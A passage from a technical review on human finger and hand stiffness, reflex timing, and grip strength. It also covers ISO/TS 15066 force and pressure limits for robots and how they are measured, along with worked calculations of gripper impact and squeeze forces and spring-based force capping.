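The absolute values are less certain. In *Characterization of Multijoint Finger Stiffness*, Milner and Franklin (1998) point out that Hajian and Howe's effective mass of about 6 grams implies a whole finger of at most 15 grams, although other researchers had put the segment next to the knuckle alone at 17 to 30 grams. Hajian and Howe's stiffness of about 0.5 N per millimeter at a force of 10 N was also half what Milner and Franklin measured. An earlier report by Hajian and Howe, apparently on the same data, gave three to four times the mass and about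 twice the stiffness. The trend is well supported, but the 6 grams is not a reliable figure for the mass of a finger.

Höppner and colleagues (2011) confirmed the trend with a device that five men held between thumb and index finger. When an electromagnet released a spring, the device pushed the fingers about 10 mm apart, and the measurement took less than 25 ms. At 10% of each man's maximum pinch force, the stiffness of the grip ranged from 0.05 to 0.25 N per millimeter. At 60%, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 N per millimeter. In each man, stiffness increased nearly linearly with pinch force, by a factor of between 2.2 and 5.6.

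Even these tensed fingers are softer than a loaded fingertip pad. At ten percent of maximum force, about 3 N in this experiment, the exponential law for tapping gives the pad a stiffness of about 8 N per millimeter, at least 30 times that of the grip. The joints therefore provide most of the compliance once the finger has had time to move. In the first few milliseconds, the finger's inertia limits its movement, so the pad has to absorb the impact.

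The joints can limit contact force only if the finger has room to move. When two jaws close on a finger from opposite sides, they compress the skin and bone, and bending a joint does not relieve the pressure.

A finger's stiffness also depends on the direction of the push. Milner and Franklin clamped five men's fingertips to a motor that moved each fingertip 4 mm in eight directions. The finger was always stiffest roughly along the line of its first bone. Depending on posture and effort, it was 1.5 to 8 times as stiff in that direction as in its softest one. The difference was greatest when the finger was extended and pushing forward, as in poking. A finger in that position yields much less to a jaw that meets it end-on than to one that meets it from the palm side.

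Pressing harder stiffens a finger, but a person can also stiffen it without pressing harder, by tensing both muscles in an opposing pair. Zhang and Deng explain that the difference between the two muscles' pulls sets the torque at a joint, while the sum sets the stiffness. In one of Milner and Franklin's comparisons, the torque at the knuckle was more than five times as high in one task as in another, but the stiffness was 30% lower. They attribute such mismatches to differences in how much the opposing muscles worked against each other.

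Höppner, Große-Dunker and colleagues (2017), in *Key Insights into Hand Biomechanics*, asked people to try to stiffen their pinch grip while holding its force constant, with feedback after each attempt. On average, the subjects raised the stiffness by about 20% of the highest value measured, and they could raise it more at higher forces.

In Milner and Franklin's experiment, fingers at 20% of maximum effort were two to four times as stiff as relaxed fingers, measured in the stiffest direction. Milner and Franklin infer that a finger at full effort is at least five times as stiff as a relaxed one. They measured stiffness 130 to 150 ms after the push on the finger began, so reflexes may have contributed. Höppner and colleagues' measurements ended too soon for reflexes to contribute, and still show a severalfold change in some subjects. The nervous system therefore partly controls how much the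 hand yields, by tensing or relaxing the muscles before contact. A worker who is gripping a part when a gripper jaw makes contact has a stiffer hand than one whose fingers are loose.

### Before the reflexes act

After contact, the nervous system needs time to respond. Zhang and Deng give about 30 ms for the stretch reflex, in which a stretched muscle contracts. A further response through the brain's cortex follows 20 to 30 ms later. When a held object starts to slip, the grip tightens after about 74 ms. A voluntary reaction takes 150 ms or more.

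The table applies these delays to the earlier example of a jaw closing at 50 mm per second, with a servo that acts like a spring of 10 N per millimeter. The forces are for a finger that stops the jaw completely, so a finger that gives way would feel less force.

| Event | Time after contact | Further travel of the jaw's target | Force if nothing yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact peak in a fingertip tap | 4 ms | 0.2 mm | 2 N |
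| Stretch reflex | 30 ms | 1.5 mm | 15 N |
| Cortical part of the stretch response | 50–60 ms | 2.5–3 mm | 25–30 N |
| Grip reflex | 74 ms | 3.7 mm | 37 N |
| Fastest voluntary reactions | 150 ms | 7.5 mm | 75 N |

For the first 30 ms, only the pads, the joints and the tension already in the muscles can soften the contact. The two reflexes that follow help a person hold on to things, but they can raise the contact force. The stretch reflex pulls the limb back toward where it was, against the push, and the grip reflex makes the hand squeeze harder. A person can deliberately pull the hand away only later, and only if it is free.

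### Is the hand underactuated?

Engineers call a robot finger underactuated if it has fewer motors than joints, so that how it closes depends partly on contact forces. The fingers in the cadaver experiments are much like this, since one pull on the deep flexor bends three joints, and if an obstacle stopped one joint, the others could keep bending.

The human finger is not underactuated, though, if we count its muscles. Hu and colleagues describe four independent motions: bending at each of the three joints and moving sideways at the knuckle. Tendons can pull but not push, so controlling four motions in both directions takes at least five tendons. Milner and Franklin count seven muscles for the index finger.

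People use much less of this freedom than the count suggests. *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation* found that the main pattern in hand movements was all four fingers opening and closing together. It attributes this mostly to overlap between the brain areas that control different fingers. The paddle experiment, by contrast, shows strong mechanical coupling when the fingers are free to move. According to *Neuromuscular control* (2023), a review of how muscles produce movement, the relative importance of neural and mechanical coupling is often debated. *Variable and Asymmetric Range of Enslaving* found that fingers can act independently over a small range of flexion, which would make sense if the links between them have some slack.

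The human hand has many actuators and tends to use them in groups. This matters to designers who copy it, because the small muscles and extensors of a human finger can change how force divides among the joints from one moment to the next, and can stiffen the whole finger when needed. In an underactuated robot finger, the linkage or tendon routing determines how the motor's force is divided.

### How hard a hand can squeeze

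If the hand's anatomy capped its contact force, the cap should appear in tests of grip strength. In *International norms for adult handgrip strength*, Tomkinson, Lang and colleagues (2024) combined such tests from 100 studies of 2.4 million adults in 69 countries and regions. In most of the studies, people squeezed a handle as hard as they could two or three times with each hand. Median strength peaked between the ages of 30 and 39, at 49.7 kilograms (about 488 N) for men and 29.7 kilograms (about 291 N) for women.

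Both figures exceed the 235 N maximum of the Robotiq gripper described earlier. Even at the fifth percentile, women in their thirties reach about 190 N. The comparison is inexact because a hand spreads its force over the palm and four fingers, while the gripper presses with two narrow jaws. Squeezing with the thumb and one finger is also much weaker, at 25 to 40 N for the men in the 2011 pinch experiment.

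All of this force passes through the same soft pads, loose joints and linked tendons that soften a light touch. They determine where the force goes and how quickly it rises, but once the pads have flattened and the fingers have closed around the object, the muscles can keep adding force up to the limit of their strength, which is far above what most handling needs. In the lifting experiments described earlier, people used less than 1% of a typical adult's full grip because they tensed their muscles so little.

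## How much force on a person is allowed and how it is measured

The most widely used limits allow a robot to squeeze a trapped hand or finger with up to 140 N, less than a third of the median grip strength of men in their thirties. This figure comes from ISO/TS 15066, and according to Robotiq, an annex of ISO 10218-2:2025 gives the same value. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), contains the underlying table and notes that ISO/TS 15066 adopted its values.

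The table doubles the limit for transient contact, so a brief impact on a hand may reach 280 N. It gives no multiplier for the skull, forehead or face, and the limit for the face is 65 N.

The table also limits the peak pressure at each spot. On the hand, the limit ranges from 300 N per square centimeter at the pad of the dominant forefinger to 190 N per square centimeter on the back of the non-dominant hand. The lower limit equals 1,900 kPa, about 100 times the mean pressure under a fingertip pressing on a plate with 4 N.

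A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit, and its area determines which it reaches first. A force of 140 N spread evenly over a square just under 9 mm wide on the back of the hand produces a pressure of 190 N per square centimeter. Real contacts concentrate pressure at their edges, so they can reach the pressure limit first even when the area is larger. With broad or padded surfaces, the pressure may be negligible, and DGUV explains that the force limit then protects the deeper tissue. Zanella and colleagues suggest raising the permitted force in proportion to the contact area, but this would remove that protection.

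ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the text of ISO 10218-2, labels the annex with the limits and the annex on testing "informative", which means they give guidance and set no requirements. Robotiq nevertheless describes the limits as the industry benchmark. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a whole application, including the workpiece and the program, can count as collaborative, so a gripper cannot qualify by itself.

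Part 1 of the standard, which covers the arm without a gripper, includes a force threshold lower than every force limit in DGUV's table. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots* that an arm belongs to Class I if its moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, its tool can move no faster than 250 mm per second and it can press with no more than 50 N. The manufacturer has to show this without relying on safety functions, and in this respect the 50 N threshold resembles a passive force limit.

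### Where the limits come from

The force limits are meant to prevent injury, and the pressure limits are based on pain. To set the force limits, DGUV's research institute, IFA, evaluated 180 publications and chose values meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which accident researchers use. The factor of two for brief contacts also comes from the literature, where the reported factors were at least two and usually higher.

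The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small metal plunger slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 adults and recorded when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, which means three quarters of them were at or below it. A contact at the limit would therefore hurt most people slightly. The limits rest on the assumption that pain begins well before injury.

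Neither source tested the force limits on people, but Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, did between 2015 and 2019. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports impact and pinching tests on 112 people, with blunt and semi-sharp surfaces. It calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary because those limits rest on unverified data from the literature. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says that the standards committees have the new results and will consider them in the next revision, so the current 140 N limit will probably change.

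### How the hand deforms in an impact

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) used data from these tests in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* to work out how far each part of the body gives way under a given force. In the tests they used, a pendulum struck the subjects with an aluminum block, 14 mm square with rounded edges, while sensors recorded the force and deformation. They left out the slow pinching tests because tissue resists less when compressed slowly, and the resulting curves would have made robots look safer than they are.

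The researchers divided each force recording by its own maximum so that they could compare people at the same stage of an impact. At each stage, they took the 75th percentile of the forces and the median of the deformations. The resulting curve begins with a soft section, the "toe", and continues as a stiffer, nearly straight line. They approximated the curve with two straight lines.

The block was smaller than many robot parts, so they also scaled the forces up to get limits for blunt contact. They based the scaling on an earlier experiment with blocks of different sizes, in which the maximum force changed but the maximum deformation stayed about the same. Pain therefore seemed to depend on how far the tissue deformed. The table gives their results for the hand, with the Mainz pressure limits in the last column.

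| Part of the hand | Stiffness of toe (N/mm) | Toe ends at (mm) | Stiffness of straight part (N/mm) | New force limit for impacts (N) | Pressure limit for squeezing (N/cm²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forefinger pad | 23.4 | 3.4 | 66.5 | 410 | 270–300 |
| Forefinger end joint | 39.1 | 2.2 | 89.2 | 400 | 220–280 |
| Base of the thumb | 10.7 | 7.3 | 29.5 | 260 | 200 |
| Palm | 15.5 | 6.4 | 52.0 | 360 | 260 |
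| Back of the hand | 28.2 | 2.5 | 48.0 | 250 | 190–200 |

According to these results, the current impact limit of 280 N is slightly too high for the back of the hand and the base of the thumb, and lower than necessary for the fingertip and palm.

Even at the start of the fingertip's curve, the stiffness is far higher than the 0.25 N per millimeter that Jindrich and colleagues found at first touch. Part of the difference comes from the scaling. Behrens and Zimmermann also cut off the flat beginning of each curve, because robots cannot detect such low forces.

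ISO/TS 15066 gives a single stiffness for the whole hand, 75 N per millimeter. This value came from the same literature search as the force limits, and nobody had checked it by experiment. It omits the soft toe at the start of the force curve and does not distinguish the fingertip from the base of the thumb. Compared with the straight parts of the new curves, it is about 2.5 times too stiff for the base of the thumb and somewhat too soft for the forefinger's end joint. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that tests combining the new limits with the old stiffnesses would give wrong results and could endanger workers.

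### Taking a measurement

The first step is to choose the body part and the kind of contact. For a gripper, the obvious case is a hand or finger caught between the jaws, or between one jaw and the workpiece. DGUV accepts clamping only for the arms and hands, and only where the designer cannot prevent it entirely. It also calls for a way for trapped people to free themselves, so a gripper that stays closed when the power fails needs a release even if its force is below 140 N.

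The tester then prepares an instrument that yields roughly as the body part would. Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012) described an early prototype in *Collaborative Robotics*. For the hand, the instrument usually has a force sensor, a spring of 75 N per millimeter and a 7 mm pad of firm rubber. It must stay fixed during the test and, with a gripper, must also fit between the jaws. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), a specification for these measurements, has a separate section on pinching where there is little room for the instrument.

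Next, the robot performs the motion. DGUV lets testers rely on a force or speed limit only if it is a designated safety function. They have to switch off any other limit or assume the worst case. Testers therefore cannot rely on a learned policy to close the gripper gently, even if it usually does.

The instrument should record the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a filter removes frequencies above 100 Hz. In a clamping test, the tester compares any initial peak with the transient limit of 280 N, and the force that remains afterward with the quasi-static limit of 140 N. A pressure-sensitive film on the pad shows where the load is concentrated. DGUV says that pressure usually determines the result when a robot clamps a hand, because tools and workpieces have edges. If any value is too high, the first step is to reduce the robot's force or speed. If the pressure is still too high, the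 designer has to change the hardware, for example by using larger surfaces, padding or an elastic gripper.

Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a suitable speed for one contact point and one body part, without measuring pressure. They estimate that three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and any change to the robot's workplace can require new tests.

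Robotiq describes such a test of its Hand-E gripper. The company closed the gripper on an instrument with a spring and pad, at maximum speed and force and with no safety functions active. With the standard rubber-covered fingers, the sustained force stayed below 140 N. This result is useful because it covers the highest settings a controller could select, but it applies only to those fingers, and Robotiq's article reports no pressure measurements.

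Robotiq also argues that a gripper's rated maximum force is unsuitable for this purpose because damping in the body part reduces the force that reaches it. That may be true of the initial peak, but in a sustained squeeze, damping has no effect once the jaws stop moving, and the hand bears whatever force the gripper still exerts.

### Why the instrument's stiffness matters

In an impact, a stiffer instrument gives a higher reading because its spring absorbs the energy of the moving parts over a shorter distance, which takes more force. For a simple spring, the peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness, so a spring four times as stiff doubles the reading. In a slow squeeze, however, if the motor stalls at a fixed force, the spring compresses until its force matches the motor's, and the final reading is the same with any spring. This may partly explain why DGUV found that changing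 the spring altered the measured forces only slightly.

The pad also makes the instrument softer. Behrens and Zimmermann found that a 75 N/mm spring with the pad in front of it acts like a 47.5 N/mm spring, which is close to their values for the palm and the back of the hand. They recommend a 150 N/mm spring for the forefinger and a 40 N/mm spring for the base of the thumb.

None of these combinations reproduces the soft toe. Reproducing it would take a much softer pad, but the pressure film would wrinkle on that pad and show false peaks. Because the firm pad absorbs less energy than real tissue, the measured impact force tends to be too high, and robots have to move more slowly than they would need to for a real hand.

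Few testers have a separate instrument for every body part. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a spreadsheet with a guide, adjusts the limits to the instrument that the tester has. It first calculates the energy E that the body part absorbs as the force rises from F_D, the force at which the robot detects a contact, to the limit. It then finds the force at which the instrument would have absorbed the same energy. For an instrument of stiffness k, the adjusted limit is

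F_new = √(F_D² + 2kE)

The back of the hand has a new limit of 250 N and a detection threshold of 50 N. Between these two forces, the tissue absorbs about 0.64 joules. The instrument with the 75 N per millimeter spring and the pad has an overall stiffness of about 47.6 N per millimeter, which gives an adjusted limit of 252 N. The adjustment is tiny because the instrument is about as stiff as the back of the hand. The spreadsheet rounds the limit to 250 N and adds a pressure limit of 205 N per square centimeter.

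The base of the thumb is much softer and absorbs about 1.2 joules before it reaches its limit of 260 N. On the same instrument, the formula gives an adjusted limit of about 340 N, so an impact measured at 340 N would load the thumb with only about 260 N. The back of the hand still has the lowest adjusted limit of any part of the hand, so testers who do not know which part the robot will hit can use 250 N for all of them.

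The conversion applies to impacts, and IFA describes the results as idealized reference values. It does not account for how the robot's controller reacts to the contact, which can differ between hard and soft obstacles. More of the robot's mass may also contribute to a softer, longer contact. IFA therefore recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard setup and one with a soft setup.

### Which limit applies to a brief clamp?

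ISO/TS 15066 defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently, so testers can read it as allowing either 140 or 280 N when a robot traps a hand and releases it within half a second. Which reading they choose also affects the hand's effective mass, the mass it presents at the point of contact. The specification gives 0.6 kg for a hand and 40 kg for the back, but a trapped hand behaves more like an immovable object.

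Kirschner and colleagues used the specification's impact formula and the 280 N limit to calculate how fast four robot arms could move under the different readings. The formula allowed about 1.25 to 1.3 meters per second with a hand of 0.6 kg, but only 0.28 to 0.40 with an immovable hand. They did not test the higher speeds because they expected forces above the instrument's 500 N capacity. At the lower speeds, where the formula predicted about 280 N, they measured peaks from 228 to 427 N.

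They also estimated the robot's mass in more detail for the one arm they had a full model of. With that estimate, the formula allowed a higher speed, and the force reached 413 N. They conclude that nobody should use the formula to estimate impact forces on a trapped hand. They also want the standard to use separate terms for whether a body part can move and for how long the force lasts.

DGUV's test procedure applies the higher limit to the initial peak and the lower, quasi-static limit to the force that remains. Zanella and colleagues are more cautious. Where a robot could clamp someone, they would use the quasi-static limit and assume that the body part cannot move. For the arm in their example, this reduces the average permitted speed near a hand from about 2.2 meters per second to about 0.6.

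A gripper traps whatever its jaws close on, so the stricter definition fits it better. If the initial peak force also stays below 140 N, the gripper meets the limit under either definition.

### Pressure across a whole robot hand

A hand with several fingers touches a person in many places, and a test at one spot can miss the worst contact. Knoop, Bächer and Beardsley (2017), in *Contact Pressure Distribution as an Evaluation Metric for Human-Robot Hand Interactions*, argue for measuring the pressure over the entire grasp. The Disney researchers first tried a glove with pressure sensors. They found no arrangement of sensors that would detect every contact with robot hands of different shapes, so they wrapped a rigid cylinder, 50 mm across, in film that changes color under pressure.

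Researchers compared a 27-year-old man's grip with that of the Pisa/IIT SoftHand, a robot hand whose single motor drives 19 joints. The robot hand is mostly hard plastic under a soft glove. The man squeezed with 500 N and the robot with 50 N, roughly the force of a strong handshake. The man's grip spread the force over a large area without sharp pressure peaks. The robot's grip was a tenth as strong but had a smaller contact area and higher peak pressures.

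The comparison involved one person and one robot hand. The robot's peak pressures exceeded the film's range of 0.6 megapascals, which is less than a third of the lowest pressure limit for the human hand, so the film could not show whether the robot exceeded that limit. In informal trials, however, Knoop and colleagues found that the robot hand could cause discomfort and pain at 50 N, about a third of the permitted squeezing force. The designer of a multi-fingered hand therefore needs a pressure map as well as a force reading, made with a less sensitive film if the map is to check pain limits.

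### Whom the limits leave out

The ISO limits apply to working adults in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. The standard does not cover consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, medical and healthcare robots, or machines that lift people. A humanoid that hands a cup to a child at home is not covered, even if its gripper is identical to one used in a factory.

The experiments have similar gaps. The Mainz subjects were healthy adults, and Behrens and Zimmermann describe their curves as representing people of working age. Three other studies tested only men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Koreans, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy subjects. *The influence of contact body size on superficial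 and deep tissue pain* had only 11 subjects and excluded anyone with a clotting disorder or past injuries.

These studies are also difficult to combine. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* compared its results for 37 people with earlier ones and found large differences, which it attributes to different contact conditions. Designers therefore have no simple factor for lowering the 140 N for a child, a frail older person or someone who bruises easily.

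Repeated or prolonged contact can also harm workers, even healthy ones. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot that guides a person's arm or helps carry a load can strain muscles and joints over time, and that existing standards do not address this harm.

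## Calculating the force of an impact and of a squeeze

An engineer can estimate whether a gripper will meet the 140 and 280 N limits before building it, but must calculate the forces of an impact and a squeeze separately. A soft pad lowers the force of the impact but not the squeeze. A spring can limit the force of the squeeze if all of the motor's force passes through it and a mechanical stop limits how far the motor can compress it. The worked examples use invented round numbers for illustration.

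### From energy to peak force

The standard calculation treats the robot and the hand as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the hand's soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the peak force step by step. A robot of effective mass m_R moves at speed v toward a hand of mass m_H, which is at rest. On contact, the spring starts to compress, which slows the robot and pushes the hand forward. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, because the spring then stops getting shorter. The total momentum stays the same throughout, so this shared speed is

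v × m_R/(m_R + m_H)

The two bodies still have kinetic energy at that moment, and the rest of the robot's original energy is in the spring. Subtracting one from the other gives a spring energy of ½mv², where m is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

m = m_R × m_H/(m_R + m_H)

A linear spring of stiffness k that exerts a force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

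F = v√(km)

Here v is in meters per second, m in kilograms and k in newtons per meter, so a stiffness of 75 N per millimeter is 75,000 N per meter.

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a hand at 0.5 meters per second. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 6 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg gripper would count as 4 kg. With the specification's values for the hand, an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N per millimeter, the reduced mass is 0.52 kg and the peak force is about 99 N.

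The robot arrives with 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, but only 0.065 joules, or 13%, goes into compressing the hand. The rest remains kinetic energy of the robot and the hand, which are both moving at 0.43 meters per second when the force peaks. The peak comes (π/2)√(m/k), or about 4 ms, after contact. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) simulates a controller that lowers a robot's effective mass and so allows higher speeds. However, a controller running at 1,000 Hz completes only about four cycles before the force peaks in an impact this short.

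### Free hands and trapped hands

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, so a heavier robot adds little force if the hand is free to move. Even an infinitely heavy robot would raise the peak in the illustration only from 99 to 106 N. If the hand is trapped, it acts like an infinitely heavy object, and m becomes the robot's full effective mass. The tissue then absorbs all 0.5 joules, and the force peaks at 274 N.

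Svarny and colleagues saw a similar contrast with their third robot, an industrial arm that weighs about 255 kg. Without a pad, the arm's impact force stayed below 280 N at speeds up to 0.6 meters per second as long as the measuring device could slide. With the device fixed in place, the force in one direction exceeded 500 N at speeds above 0.3 meters per second, even though a pad on the arm detected the contact and triggered a stop.

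Testers usually fix the instrument in place, so the reading corresponds to a trapped hand. *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (Caneschi, Bottin and Rosati, 2026) gives the free-hand conversion from ISO's measurement specification, which multiplies the reading by √(m_H/(m_H + m_R)). In the illustration, this converts 274 N back to 99 N. (The paper's formula for the force has an extra factor of √2 that does not follow from its energy equation.) Using the conversion for a hand between gripper jaws would be a serious mistake, because that hand cannot move away.

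Most grippers close much more slowly than an arm moves. At 50 mm per second, the speed in the earlier example, a jaw with an effective mass of 4 kg would hit a trapped hand with a peak force of only 27 N. However, a geared motor can make a light jaw act like a much heavier one. In a slow gripper with a strong motor, the squeeze after the impact is therefore more dangerous than the impact.

### Adding a pad

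A pad on the robot and the tissue of the hand act as two springs in series. The same force passes through both and their compressions add up, so the combined stiffness k is given by

1/k = 1/k_pad + 1/k_tissue

The pad and hand together are always softer than either one alone. A pad with a stiffness of 10 N/mm lowers the stiffness in the illustration from 75 to 8.8 N/mm. At 0.5 m/s, this reduces the peak force on a free hand from 99 to 34 N. The pad compresses by 3.4 mm and the hand by less than 0.5 mm.

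With a soft pad, the calculated force also depends less on the stiffness of the tissue, which varies a lot between people and is hard to measure. *Safeguarding Crushing Points by Limitation of Forces* (Mewes and Mauser, 2003) used 500 N per millimeter for a finger, almost seven times the specification's value for the hand. With that figure, the force in the illustration is 255 N without the pad and 36 N with it.

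In measurements on a power-operated sliding door, a hard steel edge produced a peak force of almost 1,000 N. Two different rubber edges reduced it to about 350 and 180 N at the same motor power.

### When the pad runs out of travel

The pad cushions the impact only while it can still compress. At 1 meter per second, the pad in the illustration would have to compress by 6.8 mm, and the force would peak at 68 N. If the pad has only 5 mm of travel, it bottoms out at 50 N, after absorbing 0.125 joules. The pad and the hand together must absorb 0.261 joules, so the hand absorbs the remaining 0.136 joules and the force rises to 143 N, compared with 198 N without a pad.

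Svarny and colleagues derived a general formula for this case. For a pad with travel d,

F = √(k_tissue × (mv² − k_pad × d²))

This formula predicted the forces in the padded collisions better than the formula that leaves out the pad. However, it assumes the pad has compressed fully, so it underestimates the force if the pad still has travel left. The pad in the illustration compresses fully at about 0.74 meters per second. At 0.7 meters per second, this formula gives 21 N, while the series formula gives the correct figure of 47 N.

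If there is room for only a thin pad, a stiffer one may work better. With 5 mm of travel and a speed of 1 m/s, the best linear pad in the illustration has a stiffness of about 17 N/mm. The force peaks at 85 N, just as the pad reaches full compression. A softer pad stores less energy over the same distance and leaves more for the hand to absorb.

The table gives the peak impact forces in newtons for the illustration's 4 kg robot. It leaves out any push from the motor.

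| Surface of the robot | Free hand, 0.5 m/s | Free hand, 1 m/s | Trapped hand, 0.5 m/s | Trapped hand, 1 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pad | 99 | 198 | 274 | 548 |
| 10 N/mm pad, unlimited travel | 34 | 68 | 94 | 188 |
| 10 N/mm pad, 5 mm travel | 34 | 143 | 237 | 530 |
| 17 N/mm pad, 5 mm travel | 43 | 85 | 208 | 518 |

Thin pads give a trapped hand little protection. A pad can absorb only a fixed amount of energy before it is fully compressed, and a trapped hand has to absorb much more energy than a free one. This probably helps explain why the air-filled pads in Svarny and colleagues' tests lowered the peak force much less when the measuring device could not move than when it could.

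### The squeeze

Once the jaw, the pad and the hand have stopped moving, the same force acts on all three. If the motor can sustain 200 N at the jaw, which is within the range of the Robotiq gripper described earlier, a trapped hand is squeezed with a force of 200 N.

With unlimited travel, the 10 N per millimeter pad would compress by 20 mm before its force matched the motor's. With 5 mm of travel, it would bottom out at 50 N, and the motor would keep pushing through the flattened pad until the force reached 200 N. If the jaw kept moving at 50 mm per second, the force would reach 200 N after about 50 ms without a pad, 150 ms with 5 mm of travel and 450 ms with unlimited travel. The pad therefore gives a controller or a person more time to react, but if neither does, the force still reaches 200 N.

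Mewes and Mauser recorded this sequence on powered doors. When a door hit something and the drive did not reverse, the force dropped from its initial peak to the motor's force and stayed there. Immediate reversal left only a short pulse of force.

The impact formula can therefore make clamping seem safer than it is. Svarny and colleagues used their version, with the 140 N limit, to calculate that a pad would raise the KUKA iiwa's permissible speed in a clamping contact from 0.16 to 0.32 meters per second. That calculation leaves out the motor, and in their own tests the iiwa's clamping force exceeded 140 N even with the pad.

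### How a spring can cap the squeeze

Suppose a spring connects the gripper's drive to its finger. When the finger meets a hand and stops, the drive can keep moving and compress the spring. The force on the hand then depends on how far the drive travels after contact. If a mechanical end stop limits that distance, it also limits the force, however strong the motor is.

The greatest compression of the spring is the "interference", the distance by which the hand overlaps the space the finger would otherwise move into. For a hand of thickness h, it is h − g, where g is the gap that remains between the jaws when the drive reaches its end stop with nothing in the way. The spring keeps the force below a limit F_max if

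k × (h − g) ≤ F_max

For example, if a hand is 40 mm thick, the jaws close completely and the force limit is 140 N, the spring's stiffness can be at most 140/40 = 3.5 N/mm. The 200 N motor compresses the spring by 40 mm and then hits the end stop, so it cannot squeeze the hand any harder. The hand also compresses slightly, which would lower the force to about 134 N, so leaving this out of the formula makes the estimate conservative.

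All of the motor's force has to pass through the spring. A spring that only pulls the jaws open again does not do this, because it sits beside the drive and the motor can push the finger directly. A soft pad on the jaw would work in principle, but it would have to compress by 40 mm. A spring behind the finger would also need 40 mm of travel. With only 20 mm, it would bottom out at 70 N, and the hand would then bear the motor's full 200 N.

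A spring in the right place does not cap the force without the end stop. In *Proprioception-Based Grasping for Unknown Objects Using a Series-Elastic-Actuated Gripper*, Chen and Ciocarlie (2018) built a gripper with series elastic actuators, which have a spring between each motor and the tendon that bends a finger joint. To tighten a grasp, the controller is designed to hold the joints still while the motors wind the springs further, so the maximum force depends on the motors. A physical stop would limit the winding whatever the controller commanded.

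A spring that limits contact force can also measure it. *Self-Sensing Compliant Anthropomorphic Hand for Speed-Dictated Shared Force Control in Teleoperation* (2026) describes a robot hand that detects contact through springs in series with its tendons. Choosing the springs' stiffness meant trading sensitivity against range, and the force estimate stops rising under heavy loads.

In the formula, h has to be the thickness of the thickest body part that fits between the jaws. If the jaws in the illustration open to 80 mm, they could close on a forearm, and the 3.5 N per millimeter spring would allow up to 280 N. The motor would stall first, at 200 N, but that is still too much. To keep the force below 140 N for anything that fits, the stiffness would have to be 1.75 N per millimeter.

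Thicker fingertips can also raise the force above the cap. If someone fits tips that are each 5 mm thicker without moving the end stop, the interference for a 40 mm hand grows to 50 mm and the force to 175 N.

If both fingers move, each can have its own spring. The two springs act in series, so each can have a stiffness of 7 N per millimeter and needs only 20 mm of travel. This works only if the hand can shift until both springs compress equally. If something holds the hand closer to one finger, that finger's spring compresses further and presses harder.

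### The price in grip

A spring soft enough for a thick hand grips thin objects weakly. On a 10 mm object, the 3.5 N per millimeter spring compresses by only 10 mm and exerts 35 N. Friction has to carry the object's weight, and it acts on both sides, so the greatest mass the gripper can hold is

mass = 2 × friction coefficient × grip force/9.81

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the gripper can hold about 3.6 kg. Chen and Ciocarlie's experiments used rubber fingertips with a coefficient of 1.2, which would raise the limit to 8.6 kg, and vinyl ones with a coefficient of 0.4, which would lower it to 2.9 kg. These figures are for an object that hangs still, so a robot that lifts quickly or bumps into things needs a margin. On a sheet 2 mm thick, the spring exerts only 7 N.

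Preload reduces this problem. The builder compresses the spring during assembly and holds it there with a stop inside the finger, so that it already pushes with a force F₀ before it compresses any further. The condition becomes

F₀ + k × (h − g) ≤ F_max

More preload requires a softer spring, but the force then varies less with the object's thickness. The table continues the example, with a force of 140 N on a hand 40 mm thick and a friction coefficient of 0.5 in every row.

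| Preload (N) | Highest stiffness (N/mm) | Grip on a 10 mm object (N) | Mass it can hold (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.5 | 35 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 1.75 | 88 | 8.9 |
| 105 | 0.88 | 114 | 11.6 |
| 140 | 0 | 140 | 14.3 |

The last row describes a constant-force mechanism, which pushes with the same force however far it is compressed. *Adaptive and Multi-object Grasping via Deformable Origami Modules* (2025) presents a gripper whose folded modules behave this way within a certain range of deformation.

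Preload also reduces safety. Raising the grip on a 10 mm thick part from 35 to 114 N also raises the force on a person's finger of the same thickness from 35 to 114 N. The spring also does not yield until the contact force exceeds the preload. Up to that point, the robot's finger acts as if it were rigidly attached to the drive, so the spring does not soften a light impact.

For wide parts, the designer could instead move the end stop so that the jaws never close completely. If every part is at least 30 mm wide, a remaining gap of 25 mm would leave room for a single finger. The spring could then have a stiffness of 9.3 N per millimeter, but the gripping force on a 30 mm part would fall from 105 to 47 N.

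### Where the formulas can go wrong

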